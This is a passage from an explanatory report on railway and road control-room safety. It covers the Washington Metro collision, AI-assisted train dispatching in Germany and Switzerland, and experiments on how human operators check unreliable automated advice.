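Maintenance staff had the same problem with priorities. The crew that replaced the component reported that the circuit was flickering between vacant and occupied. The maintenance centre opened a work order at 6:50 am on 17 June, but nobody had acted on it when the trains collided. WMATA gave priority to repairs that affected train movements, and one supervisor told investigators, "The mentality now is move trains." A circuit that wrongly shows a vacant track doesn't delay trains, so this policy can leave the most dangerous faults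 until last.

### A warning from 2005

A similar failure had occurred at WMATA in June 2005, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect one stopped train and then another. The operators of the following trains saw the danger and braked, stopping about 50 feet and 20 feet short of the trains ahead.

To check a circuit, technicians lay a wire across the rails to imitate a train's axle. The Rosslyn circuit had detected the wire near its ends but could miss a train in the middle, so engineers told technicians to test the middle too. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after Fort Totten knew of this instruction. They had tested the faulty circuit at one end after the component was replaced, and the circuit passed, but it failed when investigators put the wire in the middle.

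The engineers also wrote software to search past records for trains that the track circuits had stopped detecting. At the line's limit of 59 mph, a four-car train about 300 feet long takes 3.5 seconds to pass from one section to the next. If a section shows as vacant less than 3 seconds after the next one shows as occupied, its circuit has probably stopped detecting a train that is still there.

The engineers recommended running this search once a month on three hours of rush-hour data, but WMATA had no records showing that staff did so. Even a monthly search would have had only about a one in six chance of falling within the five days before the collision. After the accident, WMATA ran the search twice a day on all the data from the previous 24 hours. Doing this before the accident would very probably have revealed the Fort Totten fault on its first day.

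### What NTSB recommended

Three weeks after the collision, NTSB urged WMATA to check track occupancy in real time and to raise an automatic alert whenever a train disappeared. The alert should lead staff to stop trains or slow them down. In its final report it also told WMATA to:

- remove all track circuit modules of the type that had failed;
- analyse every foreseeable fault that could make the system lose a train;
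- make sure that technicians understood safety instructions and followed them;
- let employees report safety problems without fear of punishment;
- replace its oldest carriages, which gave passengers little protection in a collision.

The NTSB blamed the equipment, but also named WMATA's lack of a safety culture and weak outside supervision as contributing causes. It called for the federal government to have the power to set and enforce safety rules for urban railways.

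By July 2010 WMATA had tested 1,482 circuits and found 82 in which unwanted pulses reached the receiver. In eight of these, the pulses were strong enough to need correction. WMATA was still developing the real-time alerts. It had also switched all trains to manual driving, which keeps operators more involved. That change would not by itself have prevented this collision, because the speed limit in manual mode comes from the same track circuits and the operator of train 112 could not see the stopped train in time.

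### Old confirmations on a current display

A display can show that an operator's command was sent or that the equipment has carried it out. The Cambrian terminal was supposed to show restrictions that the block centre had confirmed. After the restart, it still showed an old confirmation, which matched the signallers' earlier commands. Comparing the display with the printed list could not reveal the fault because both recorded an earlier state.

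A message sign can mislead a road control room in the same way. Suppose a sign confirms at 8:00 that it is showing a diversion, then loses power at 8:10. If 3,000 vehicles an hour pass it and the model assumes that 20% follow the diversion, the next forecast leaves out 600 vehicles an hour that are still on the motorway.

The best protection is end-to-end confirmation, or checking the result of a command where it takes effect. On the Cambrian line that place is the screen in the cab, which is why a test train revealed a problem that the terminal did not show. On a road, a camera could be used to check the sign. The check should share as little software as possible with the command, since a fault in a shared part can affect both.

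Displays should also show the time of each confirmation. If the terminal had shown "last confirmed 22:58" after a restart at 23:10, the signallers would have had a reason to stop. The time has to come from the equipment that holds the data. The Cambrian server was still exchanging messages every half second, so stamping the old restrictions with the time of the latest message would have made them look new.

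### Missing data and empty track

In both failures, software treated missing information as if it meant there was no hazard. The Cambrian block centre received no list of restrictions and ran trains as if no restrictions applied. A safer design would require a complete list after every restart, even if it contained only "no restrictions", and would hold trains until the list arrived.

In Washington, the track circuit was designed to fail safely, with a missing signal meaning "occupied". The false signal defeated this safeguard, so the circuit did not detect the train and the rest of the system treated the track as empty. The program that set speeds used only current track occupancy, so a train detected seconds earlier did not affect the speeds it set.

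A plausibility check would have used that earlier information. The conservation rule for vehicles on a stretch of road also applies to trains. Train 214 had entered the section and had not appeared in the next one, so it had to be between them. The software could have marked the section as "unknown" and held train 112 until someone found out whether the section was clear. Marking doubtful data is also better than replacing it, as the San Diego system did when it mistook real drops in traffic for sensor faults.

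If WMATA had stopped a train for each of its 3,000 weekly "vacant" alarms, it would have stopped trains more than 400 times a day, and staff would soon have looked for ways around the rule. It first had to repair the worst circuits and reduce the false alarms. Control rooms therefore need sensors that rarely lose data if their software is to respond safely when data is lost.

### Where the comparison with road traffic ends

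A train is either in a section or it isn't, and the operator knows how many trains it has sent out. A road model estimates thousands of vehicles from detectors that miscount by several per cent, so a discrepancy of a few vehicles is normal. A check that worked on the Metro would raise constant false alarms on a motorway unless engineers allowed a much larger margin.

Roads also lack a simple safe state, because stopping a motorway, unlike stopping trains, creates a queue that other drivers may run into. When a traffic model loses its data, the sensible fallback is usually to return signals to their normal timings, withdraw the forecast and tell the operator why. Most errors in a congestion forecast cause delays rather than deaths, because drivers can still see the road ahead. Errors in warning signs can put people in danger, as in the railway cases. If the radar on Interstate 24 misses a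 queue, drivers may approach it under a 70 mph limit.

Both railway systems were wrong about facts that someone could have checked at the time, such as whether a restriction had reached a train. Neither system made a forecast. Better checks can give a traffic model the right starting point and show whether its commands took effect, but nobody can check at 8:00 how many drivers will follow a diversion by 8:30.

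## AI-supported train dispatching in Germany and Switzerland

A train dispatcher needs a forecast as well as a correct picture of the tracks. When a fault delays one train, the dispatcher has to work out which others it will obstruct over the next half hour. Then someone must decide which train goes first and whether any should turn back early or be cancelled. Deutsche Bahn (DB), Germany's national railway, has been testing software that proposes such decisions since 2020. Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) is working with research partners on methods that could automate more of them.

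In Germany, the infrastructure company and the train companies share the work of dispatching trains. According to TH Wildau (2024), a technical university near Berlin, the infrastructure company's control centre allocates the remaining track capacity and sets the order of late trains. The train companies' control centres find crews and vehicles, propose a reduced timetable, organise replacement transport and ask for trains to wait for connecting passengers. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) adds a third role, the infrastructure company's dispatchers, who watch long stretches of line and telephone the signallers. Each signaller controls a small area and sets the routes there.

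### Three trains and one track

Suppose a closure leaves a stretch of single track that only one train can use at a time. Train A could enter at 8:00 and needs 12 minutes to get through because it stops at the stations along the stretch. Trains B and C, which do not stop there, could enter at 8:01 and 8:02 and need 4 minutes each. The table shows how many minutes each train waits under three of the six possible orders.

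| Order | A waits | B waits | C waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

First come, first served is the best order for train A, but it causes more than twice as much delay as holding A until the other two trains have passed.

The answer changes if the dispatcher counts passengers instead of trains. If A carries 600 people and B and C carry 100 each, passengers lose 2,500 minutes in total when A goes first and 5,700 when it goes last. Control rooms often lack the data for this calculation. *Leit- und Sicherungstechnik S-Bahn* (2026), a report from Berlin's transport department (SenMVKU), includes DB's plan to use passenger loads in dispatching on the S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway. In May 2026 DB had not yet secured funding for the plan.

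### Optimisation and learning

Ten trains can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, before counting alternative tracks and speeds. DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, uses a program called ADA-PMB to search these options. Its engineers describe the program as an assistance system rather than a digital twin, but like a digital twin, it has a live model and a forecast.

ADA-PMB starts from a snapshot of the tracks, closures, timetable, train positions and routes already set. It works out the possible paths and speeds for each train, including where it might have to stop at a signal and start again. A mathematical solver then looks for the combination in which no two trains need the same track at the same time and delay at passenger stops is lowest, taking train priorities into account. The forecast usually covers 20 minutes, because too much changes over a longer period.

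The solver has up to 60 seconds, which may not be enough to find the best solution. But it also calculates a lower limit on the delay any solution must cause. If the best solution found so far causes 110 minutes of delay and the limit is 100, the gap is 10 out of 110, or about 9%. ADA-PMB uses a solution only if this gap is at most 10%. The guarantee applies to the modelled railway, so a solution can pass this test and still work badly if a train is slower than the data indicate.

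Machine learning has a small part in this. It suggests speeds for the solver to start its search from, and Richta (2025), who leads the work at DB InfraGO, puts the performance gain at up to about 10%. The solver can discard these suggestions, so a bad one mainly wastes computing time.

DB InfraGO had a legal reason to rely on optimisation, since it must treat competing train companies equally. *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (Richta, 2025) explains that an optimisation model has an explicit objective and constraints, which DB InfraGO could disclose to the regulator. With a learned policy, it would be harder to show a train company why its train had to wait.

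The train company DB Regio uses a different system, KI-Dispo ("KI" is German for AI), which does rely on learning. *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (Richta and Deutsch, 2024) describes a digital twin of the network in which a program learns by trial and error, as the Nashville speed-limit policy did. Unlike the Nashville system, KI-Dispo also shows its users the predicted effect of a proposal up to an hour ahead, which Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* compares to fast-forwarding a video clip.

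The simulation is a railway version of SUMO, which the Dublin researchers used for the M50. According to *Spurplan-4*, a project page from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the simulation compares the punctuality of all trains under different interventions with their punctuality under no intervention.

### What the interlocking prevents

Neither ADA-PMB nor KI-Dispo sets train routes. With ADA-PMB, a dispatcher decides whether to follow a recommendation. If the dispatcher accepts it, a signaller checks that it is safe and carries it out. KI-Dispo leaves full authority with the train company's dispatcher, who still depends on the infrastructure company for the track.

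The interlocking, the safety system that controls points and signals, guards against mistakes by the dispatcher and the signaller. It lets a train onto a route only if the track is clear, the points are locked in position and no other train has a conflicting route. If the software wrongly proposed sending two trains towards each other on the single track, and both the dispatcher and the signaller agreed, the interlocking would still block the second route. A bad forecast therefore normally causes delays rather than a collision.

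This protection is independent because the interlocking applies fixed rules to the present state of the track and does not use the forecast. The interlocking still needs correct train detection, which failed in the Washington collision. During some equipment failures, staff have to authorise movements by written procedure, so safety depends more on them.

The interlocking also permits many bad decisions. It treats full and empty trains alike, and it allows a signal to stay red for an hour. Passengers may miss the last connection, overcrowd a platform, or sit in a hot train between stations. If they lose patience and climb down onto the track, they are in danger and every train nearby has to stop.

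Trains can also reach a deadlock, in which each occupies track that the other needs. The interlocking keeps them apart, but neither can move forward until one reverses.

*Disruptions in Public Transport*, a thesis published by the University of Halle, presents software that helps dispatchers decide whether a train should wait for passengers on a late connecting service. The software simulates the options and shows how far behind schedule passengers would reach their destinations. The tests used DB's timetables and disruption data.

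### Who confirms a recommendation

In the pilots that Zieger and Richta describe, ADA-PMB displayed its recommendations in a separate window. A dispatcher had to read each one, find the trains in the main control system, judge the proposal and telephone the signaller. Zieger and Richta report that recommendations went unused as a result, especially when there were many conflicts at once, which is when a dispatcher most needs help.

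DB InfraGO plans to show recommendations in the control system. The dispatcher would accept one with a click, and the signaller would then accept or reject it. They would need to talk only if they disagreed. This would save time, but it would remove a conversation in which either might have mentioned something missing from the model. Rejecting a recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it, to guard against automation bias.

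Since March 2025, a pilot on parts of the line between Munich and Lindau has sent recommendations directly to the signallers, with no dispatcher watching the trains. The interlocking gives the same protection there as elsewhere, but only one person, rather than two, judges whether the order makes sense.

### How much delay the systems avoided

KI-Dispo runs as a pilot on the S-Bahn networks of Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich, and since 2025 in Berlin. The expansion has been slower than planned. According to RAILTARGET's *AI to Revolutionize Rail Operations in Germany*, DB expected in 2023 to start in Berlin that year and in Hamburg in 2024, but Hamburg is not on DB's list for 2025.

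Deutsche Bahn (DB) says that the system avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in 2022. DB's *Digitalization and technology* gives a figure of about 95,000 minutes for 2025, or about 260 minutes a day, but no method of measurement. If the whole saving had fallen on the roughly 900 daily trains on Munich's central S-Bahn line, it would have been about 17 seconds per train. The saving was spread over several networks, so the actual average was smaller. DB also says that the system can make up delays of up to eight minutes in Stuttgart.

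DB uses the SUMO simulation both to train KI-Dispo and to evaluate interventions. If the annual figures also come from this simulation, they have the same weakness as the Dallas evaluation.

Punctuality figures also do not show whether the software helped. On the Berlin S-Bahn, the share of punctual trains fell from 93.8% in 2024 to 93.0% in 2025, the year the pilot began. But disruptions rose by about 10%, so punctuality could have fallen even if the software helped.

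Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* lists four regions that use the assistant: Frankfurt, Munich–Lindau, Stuttgart–Plochingen and North Rhine-Westphalia. The first pilot, on the Berlin S-Bahn, had ended by September 2025.

Around Frankfurt, DB InfraGO examined recommendations on the order in which trains should join a shared line. The trains ran in the recommended order 7,183 times and in a different order 3,048 times. When they ran in the recommended order, their timekeeping was better by an average of 100 seconds. Richta reports that the effect varied widely, with the largest gain at Hanau West and little effect at Frankfurt's main station.

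This comparison is stronger evidence than a simulated saving because it uses real trains. But dispatchers chose which recommendations to follow, so the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, ADA-PMB might propose sending a train ahead, and the dispatcher might hold it back because its driver has reported a fault. The fault then delays the train, but in the comparison the delay counts in the software's favour.

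The 70% agreement has a similar problem because it includes decisions that dispatchers would have made without help. Richta and Deutsch presented the same figures of 70% and 100 seconds in March 2024, so the result is also older than several of the pilots.

A randomised trial, like the one outlined for road diversions, would give a fairer estimate. DB InfraGO could hide the recommendations during randomly chosen hours while the software kept recording them.

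### AI4REALNET's simulated railway

The European project AI4REALNET studies AI for railways, electricity grids and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to AIODP's *AI4REALNET*. ZHAW's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation (AI4REALNET)* lists SBB, DB InfraGO, the Austrian company enliteAI and the Flatland Association among the partners. Both of DB's dispatching systems are older than the project.

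SBB became interested in reinforcement learning because traditional optimisation and human dispatchers could not easily cover the whole Swiss network within minutes, according to the FOSDEM talk *The Flatland Framework* (2025). Researchers test such methods in Flatland, an open-source simulator that represents a railway as a grid of cells. At each step a train can move forward, turn at a switch, stop or continue its previous action. Trains break down at random and block other trains.

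The main railway result of 2026 comes from *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, by Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues at enliteAI, SBB and the Flatland Association. They trained one policy to decide when a train should enter the network and another to choose its route. A train departs only once but passes many switches, so a single policy would have relatively few departures to learn from. The researchers trained both policies on action sequences found by a slower search program, after removing examples of trains that never arrived.

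The researchers tested the method in 50 simulated runs at each of five traffic levels. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations and at most four (5%) ended in deadlock. Nearly twice as many trains arrived as with the alternatives. With only 7 or 10 trains, an older planning method brought the most trains to their destinations.

No railway could accept losing half its trains, but this test was deliberately hard. All trains ran at the same speed, which shortened the runs and left about 64 of the 80 trains competing for track at once. A train that waited too long to depart could not finish before the run ended and counted as cancelled. The rival methods also did worse than in their original tests, which used trains of different speeds. The new method's lead may therefore be smaller when train speeds vary, which Castagna and colleagues plan to test.

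They also assumed perfect communication and enough staff and vehicles, and gave arrivals priority over short delays. No dispatcher took part, so the results apply only to fully automatic control of a simplified railway.

The project's designs for sharing decisions between people and AI are at an earlier stage. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official report on the project up to September 2025, describes three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. According to the Swiss university FHNW, people still supervise the system under full AI control, and it follows built-in safety rules.

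By then the partners had built a tool that shows operators recommendations, their context and "what if" comparisons. They had also planned an evaluation with 12 scenarios and 62 indicators, including measures of workload and trust. The report gives no results from trials with train dispatchers. The only user evaluation named in CORDIS's list of the project's publications is of a tool for electricity grids.

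### Repair times, crews and knock-on delays

Many railway forecasts depend on someone's guess, and a series of reasonable guesses can still lead to a bad decision. If a train has a faulty door, for example, the control centre can enter the expected delay by hand. The passenger magazine SIGNAL (2025) gives ten minutes as an example.

Suppose train A is ready to enter the single track at 8:00, but train B has a door fault that should take three minutes to repair. A needs 12 minutes to get through and B needs 4. If A waits for B, it enters at 8:07 and loses seven minutes. If A goes first, B is ready at 8:03 but waits until 8:12, losing nine minutes. The software therefore recommends holding A.

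At 8:03 the technician asks for three more minutes. The calculation gives the same result, and does so again at 8:06 and 8:09. B finally leaves at 8:12 and A follows at 8:16, 16 minutes late. If A had gone at 8:00, it would have cleared the track at 8:12, just as B became ready, and neither train would have waited for the other. Updating the recommendation every minute does not solve this problem. The software would need a range of likely repair times, based on how long similar faults took to repair.

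ADA-PMB can also make errors when two journeys need the same driver or train, because it does not check for this, partly for lack of data. In the example with three trains, suppose C needs a new driver at the end of the single track, and that driver is travelling on A. The best order, B, C, A, brings C there at 8:09 and the driver at 8:21. C has to wait 12 minutes for the driver, which raises the total delay from 12 minutes to 24. Sending A first would have caused a total delay of 25 minutes, so the best order saves only one minute.

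In 2025 the Berlin S-Bahn recorded more cases of relief drivers not being where they were due to take over a train. Drivers usually travel to work by S-Bahn, so a disruption delays them too. The company hires taxis for them, but on bad days it can't find enough. A model without crew data is therefore least reliable when there are many disruptions.

Missing information about the track can also lead to impossible proposals. Deutsche Bahn's *Product quality and digitalization* reports that KI-Dispo received data on construction sites and the ability to handle line closures only in 2024. DB had begun to report savings at least a year earlier.

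Knock-on delays, which one late train passes to others, make up about 40% of all delay on the Berlin S-Bahn. They often come from several disruptions at once, and DB says it can't trace them clearly to one cause. This makes it hard to forecast them or to say how many minutes a dispatcher's decision saved.

The effects of a dispatching decision can spread beyond the area that a program can calculate in time. DB InfraGO divides its network into sections, each with its own copy of the dispatching program ADA-PMB. If one copy plans for a fast train to overtake a slow one, the plan for the next section may still be based on the old order and hold an oncoming train for too long. DB InfraGO's solution is to pass planned arrivals between the copies. Because the copies finish their calculations at different times, it may take several rounds before their plans match, while the trains keep moving.

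After a dispatcher intervenes, trains may no longer be able to run in their planned order. DLR reports that KI-Dispo's simulation sometimes reached incorrect states or deadlocks when modelling such effects of its own proposals. DB commissioned work on this problem in 2022. A false deadlock can make a good proposal look useless if it occurs after the simulated intervention, or make almost any proposal look good if it occurs in the do-nothing scenario used for comparison.

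Richta warns in the second part of *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (2025) that one visible error can destroy users' trust in an AI system. She also describes the opposite danger, that a railway comes to depend on software that sometimes fails. She recommends checking whether each system needs a fallback that works without AI, and staff qualified to use it. For dispatching, those staff would need regular practice in choosing the order of trains themselves.

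## Experiments with traffic operators and unreliable advice

Most of the systems described so far rely on a person to stop a bad recommendation. Sandra Starke, Chris Baber, Natan Morar and colleagues at the University of Birmingham tested how well people do this. Their work was part of SPEEDD, a European project to bring forecasting to road traffic control. The project planned to use sensor data to propose metering rates for slip roads. They call this decision support rather than a digital twin, but it follows the same steps from live data to forecast to recommendation.

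### What operators in Grenoble looked at

For *Workflows and individual differences during visually guided routine tasks*, Starke, Baber and colleagues (2017) observed five of the six operators at a road control room in Grenoble, France. All five had worked there for at least five years. Each wore glasses that recorded the direction of their gaze 30 times a second. Two operators dealt with real incidents (a broken-down lorry and a broken-down motorbike), and the other three responded to a pretend call about an object in the road.

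The researchers divided the work into seven steps: receive the report, identify the type of incident, find it, judge its impact, start a response, check that drivers comply and close the log. At the fifth step, the logging software suggested options, and the operator could accept one or choose another. These operators already worked with a simple form of automated advice.

The operators gathered information in very different ways. One spent 24% of the viewing time on a schematic map of the roads, and the others spent at most 7%. One relied mainly on the camera screen at the desk, while others preferred a bank of eight feeds across the room. Nobody spent long on the wall of 16 fixed camera views, although one operator spotted the motorbike there.

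A warning on the map would therefore have reached some operators much sooner than others. The incident log would have been a better place for it, because all five used the log throughout. With only five operators and three kinds of incident, the researchers could not tell how much of the variation came from personal habit. They could not repeat the recordings because the control room's layout later changed.

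### Checking advice on ramp meters

Grenoble's ramp meters followed fixed schedules at the time, so checking automated metering advice would be a new task for its operators. *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018) describes three experiments with simplified versions of this task. Participants did not know how reliable the advice was, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

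In the first experiment, three traffic managers from Grenoble and 16 students each judged 32 recommendations. The screen had four panels: the recommendation, a road map, a graph of recent traffic on the ramp and a diagram of all the ramps. The recommendation could contradict the graph, or the panels could show different ramps, as might happen if some data arrived late. Participants were supposed to accept only the eight recommendations with neither fault.

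The three managers judged 97%, 100% and 97% of the cases correctly. Three students did equally well, but the other 13 scored below 95%. These 13 usually noticed when a recommendation contradicted the graph. When the recommendation fitted the graph but the panels showed different ramps, they were right in only about one case in eight.

Eye-tracking data from seven students suggest why. The weaker students looked at nearly all the panels but spent much more time on the graph than on the two panels needed to compare ramp numbers. So a record that an operator looked at a screen does not prove the operator checked it. The evidence is limited because only two of the seven students came from the stronger group. Also, the fault was visible on the screen, unlike the replaced detector readings in San Diego.

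The other two experiments varied the reliability of the advice:

| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was right | Average accuracy of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 23 students, 4 of them excluded from the analysis | 25% | 90% |
| Second | Same students | 81% | 94% |
| Third | 24 people with no traffic experience | 20% | 84% |
| Third | Same people | 50% | 86% |
| Third | Same people | 80% | 92% |

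The difference in the second experiment was not statistically significant. In the third, participants were significantly more accurate with the most reliable advice than with advice at either lower level of reliability.

Morar concludes that people sensed how reliable the advice was. In the second experiment, participants' answers typically matched the advice 25% of the time when it was 25% reliable and 81% of the time when it was 81% reliable. *Ecological interface design* (2019), the journal paper on the third experiment, also reports that participants adapted their decisions to how reliable the advice was.

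Matches between participants' answers and the advice are weak evidence for this, because a student who ignored the advice and always answered correctly would also match it 25% and 81% of the time. The last step of the second experiment provides better evidence. Participants chose between their own answer and the computer's, and they chose their own more often when the advice was poor.

Morar and Baber (2017), in *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management*, report that people tended to accept the 81% reliable advice even when it was wrong. However, participants gave wrong answers in 6% of cases, while the advice was wrong in 19%. Even if every wrong answer came from following wrong advice, participants followed at most about a third of the wrong advice.

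The third experiment also compared an older display with one that put the ramp data on the map and automatically moved the camera view to the incident. The second display cut the typical decision time from 14.3 to 10.1 seconds, with no significant change in overall accuracy. But its users' typical accuracy was 95% when most of the advice was right and 85% when most of it was wrong. With the older display, accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions. Morar suggests that combining too much information in a display may make people less likely to notice the software's errors.

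### When people know the reliability

In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber (2020) tested what happens when people know how reliable the advice is, using a financial fraud detection task rather than a traffic one. Thirty-six people first worked alone and then with software that highlighted important information. They told three groups that the software was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable and told the fourth group nothing about its reliability.

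Only the group with the 100% figure followed the advice systematically. Its typical accuracy rose to 100%, while decision time and the number of information sources viewed both halved. In the other groups, the software had little effect on where people looked. They trusted their own judgement more than the advice, although the advice was more accurate, and they scored lower than they would have by accepting every suggestion.

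No traffic forecast is 100% reliable, so a control room can't honestly reproduce the successful condition. That condition would also be dangerous if the figure were wrong, because people who look at half as much information are less likely to notice an error.

In the ramp experiments, participants were more accurate than the advice they received, probably because the task was easy. They had simple rules and all the data they needed, and they were about 90% accurate even when three-quarters of the advice was wrong. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes a more common pattern, in which the performance of a person with an aid falls between that of the person alone and that of the aid alone.

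Control room operators face both situations. They cannot work out the delay under five diversion plans faster or better than a simulation, but they may know local facts that are missing from the model, as in San Diego.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes definitions from the psychologist Mosier and colleagues, in which a commission error is following wrong advice and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it. An operator who approves a diversion onto a closed street makes a commission error. An operator on Interstate 24 who overlooks a queue because the radar missed it makes an omission error, which a button for approving recommendations cannot prevent.

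The opposite failure is disuse, or ignoring advice that is right. False alarms often cause it, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *Trustworthy AI* (2025) draws on interviews with British air traffic controllers, one of whom recalled a tool whose conflict warnings were wrong at least half the time. Controllers had to learn to pick out the real ones. The Washington Metro had thousands of alarms a week, so its controllers had little chance of doing this.

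A control room should still accept some false alarms. If an operator can check an alert with a camera in ten seconds, 20 false alarms take little more than three minutes to check, while one missed crash can leave drivers without a warning for longer than that. The same false alarm rate would be intolerable if each alert changed the signals in a town.

Researchers disagree about whether people more often rely on automation too little or too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found too little reliance more often, though the result depended heavily on context. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* explains that people often expect automation to be perfect, then underestimate it after seeing errors. But according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to stop monitoring a system properly when it is highly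 reliable. Operators in the same control room could therefore distrust new software after a few early mistakes and check it too little after it has worked well for a year.

### The arithmetic of human checking

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 95% of them are right. An operator catches 30% of the 50 wrong ones, or 15, so 35 wrong actions go ahead. If the operator never rejects good advice, checking has removed 15 errors, and its only drawback is the time it takes.

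Now suppose that the operator also wrongly rejects 5% of the good advice. This loses 47.5 useful actions on average:

wrong actions = 1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.30) = 35

good actions lost = 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 47.5

There are now 82.5 mistakes, compared with 50 if the software had acted alone. The table shows how the result depends on both rates.

| Wrong advice caught | Good advice rejected | Wrong actions | Good actions lost | Total mistakes |
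|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no checking) | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 30% | 0% | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 30% | 5% | 35 | 47.5 | 82.5 |
| 60% | 5% | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| 60% | 1% | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 |

Because most advice is good, even a low rate of wrong rejections can outweigh the benefit of catching errors. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an operator who catches 30% of the errors can reject only about 1.6% of the good recommendations before making more than 50 wrong decisions, the number that would result from accepting everything. If the operator rejects 5% of the good recommendations, about three in four rejections are mistaken.

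The total counts all mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Failing to use a good diversion may delay drivers by ten minutes, whereas sending lorries under a low bridge could block the town. In the example with 5% wrong rejections, checking prevents 15 wrong actions and loses 47.5 good ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong action does at least 3.2 times as much harm as losing a good one. This is a reason to require approval for actions that could do the most harm and to automate minor ones that are easy to reverse.

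The catch rate also depends on whether anyone reviews the requests. If half of them go through because nobody answers in time, as San Diego's "approve on timeout" setting allowed, the overall catch rate falls from 30% to 15%, and 42.5 wrong actions go ahead instead of 35. A legal duty to have a person oversee the system does not change these figures unless that person has the time and information to find errors.

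### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation can help an operator find mistakes, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence of both effects. Explanations reduced excessive reliance when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. For example, an operator can use two cameras to check that "the right lane is closed at the bridge and the queue has reached exit 12", but has nothing to check when told to "divert traffic because the delay will fall by 8%".

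Morar's second experiment found no benefit from giving reasons. In half of the trials, the computer gave a reason for its advice and participants had to give one for their answer. This raised the typical decision time from 6 to 9.5 seconds and slightly reduced accuracy when the advice was mostly right. Some participants treated the form as a separate task. Because both changes were made together, the experiment cannot show whether the delay and the loss of accuracy came from participants reading the computer's reason or writing their own.

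Stated confidence influences people, whether or not it is justified. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification, saw advice and could then change their answer. They changed it most often when the advice came from an AI described as highly confident. Evidence such as error rates and testing influenced the cadets more than it influenced similar members of the public.

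Operators cannot tell from a general reliability figure which recommendations to doubt, and this may be one reason the figure helped so little in the fraud experiment. A confidence rating for each recommendation can show them, if it is accurate. Suppose the software marks 800 of the 1,000 recommendations as high confidence, and 99% of these are right, while 79% of the other 200 are right. Those 200 then contain 42 of the 50 errors, so an operator with little time can check them first. If the ratings have never been compared with actual outcomes, they may instead direct the operator away from the errors.

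Showing operators a forecast of what will happen if they do nothing is also promising, because they can compare its first few minutes with what the cameras show. But the forecast comes from the same model as the recommendation, so the two can share an error. None of the SPEEDD experiments tested showing operators this forecast, and AI4REALNET has yet to report trials in which train dispatchers use its "what if" comparisons.

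### Asking the operator first

An operator who has to give an opinion before seeing the advice can't simply copy it. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that giving an opinion first reduces excessive reliance on advice. The traffic evidence is less clear. Morar's thesis reports that the order of the answers made no difference to accuracy or to agreement with the computer, but the abstract of Morar and Baber's paper on the same experiment says the order affected performance.

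The students could work out an answer in a few seconds, so the test may have left little room for improvement. An operator would need far longer to rank five diversion plans during a crash. A more practical version would ask the operator for one or two facts, such as how many lanes are blocked and whether the diversion route is open, before showing the recommendation. The operator may have information about these facts that the model lacks.

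The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If accepting a plan takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, some operators will accept plans they doubt. The control room could instead ask for the reason after the incident.

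### Planted errors and practice without the tool

Training with planted errors lets operators see how the software fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, which suggests that encountering errors keeps them alert. They still detected fewer failures than people working without automation.

Planted errors could also increase disuse. If training raises the share of bad advice that operators catch from 30% to 60%, but also raises the share of good advice they reject from 1% to 5%, total mistakes in the earlier example rise from 44.5 to 67.5. Instructors should therefore include plenty of good advice and measure both rates. Morar's third experiment began with practice on advice that was right half the time, but no group practised on better advice, so the experiment cannot show what effect this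 had.

Practice without the tool is meant to keep operators able to judge its advice and to work when the software fails. Most of the evidence for loss of skill comes from outside traffic control rooms. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how people may start to use a system's output instead of doing their own search and analysis.

*Road Network Operations*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), recommends keeping operators involved wherever they may have to intervene and not fully automating work that helps them understand the situation. In a traffic control room, this could mean that operators practise once a month by choosing responses to recorded incidents without the software. To learn whether monthly sessions are enough, the control room would have to compare operators who practised with operators who did not.

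### From students to control room staff

Laboratory experiments can show how changing the advice or display affects people, because researchers know the right answer and can repeat the same case. Morar could measure accuracy because simple rules determined each correct metering rate. In a real incident, nobody knows for certain which diversion would have been best.

The same simplicity makes the results hard to apply to experienced staff. The students made one decision after another, with no telephone calls, other incidents or consequences for drivers. The advice was wrong in at least 19% of cases, so they had frequent reminders to check it. An operator working eight-hour shifts may go weeks without seeing a serious error.

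*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many experiments exaggerate automation bias. Nine of the studies it covers found the bias and four did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of the bias was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks similar to their usual work, and these included all four studies that found no bias.

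Other researchers question the design of such experiments. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) examined 39 studies that claimed to have found biased decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to work out the best choice. Without that information, participants may decide poorly because the task is badly defined rather than because they are biased.

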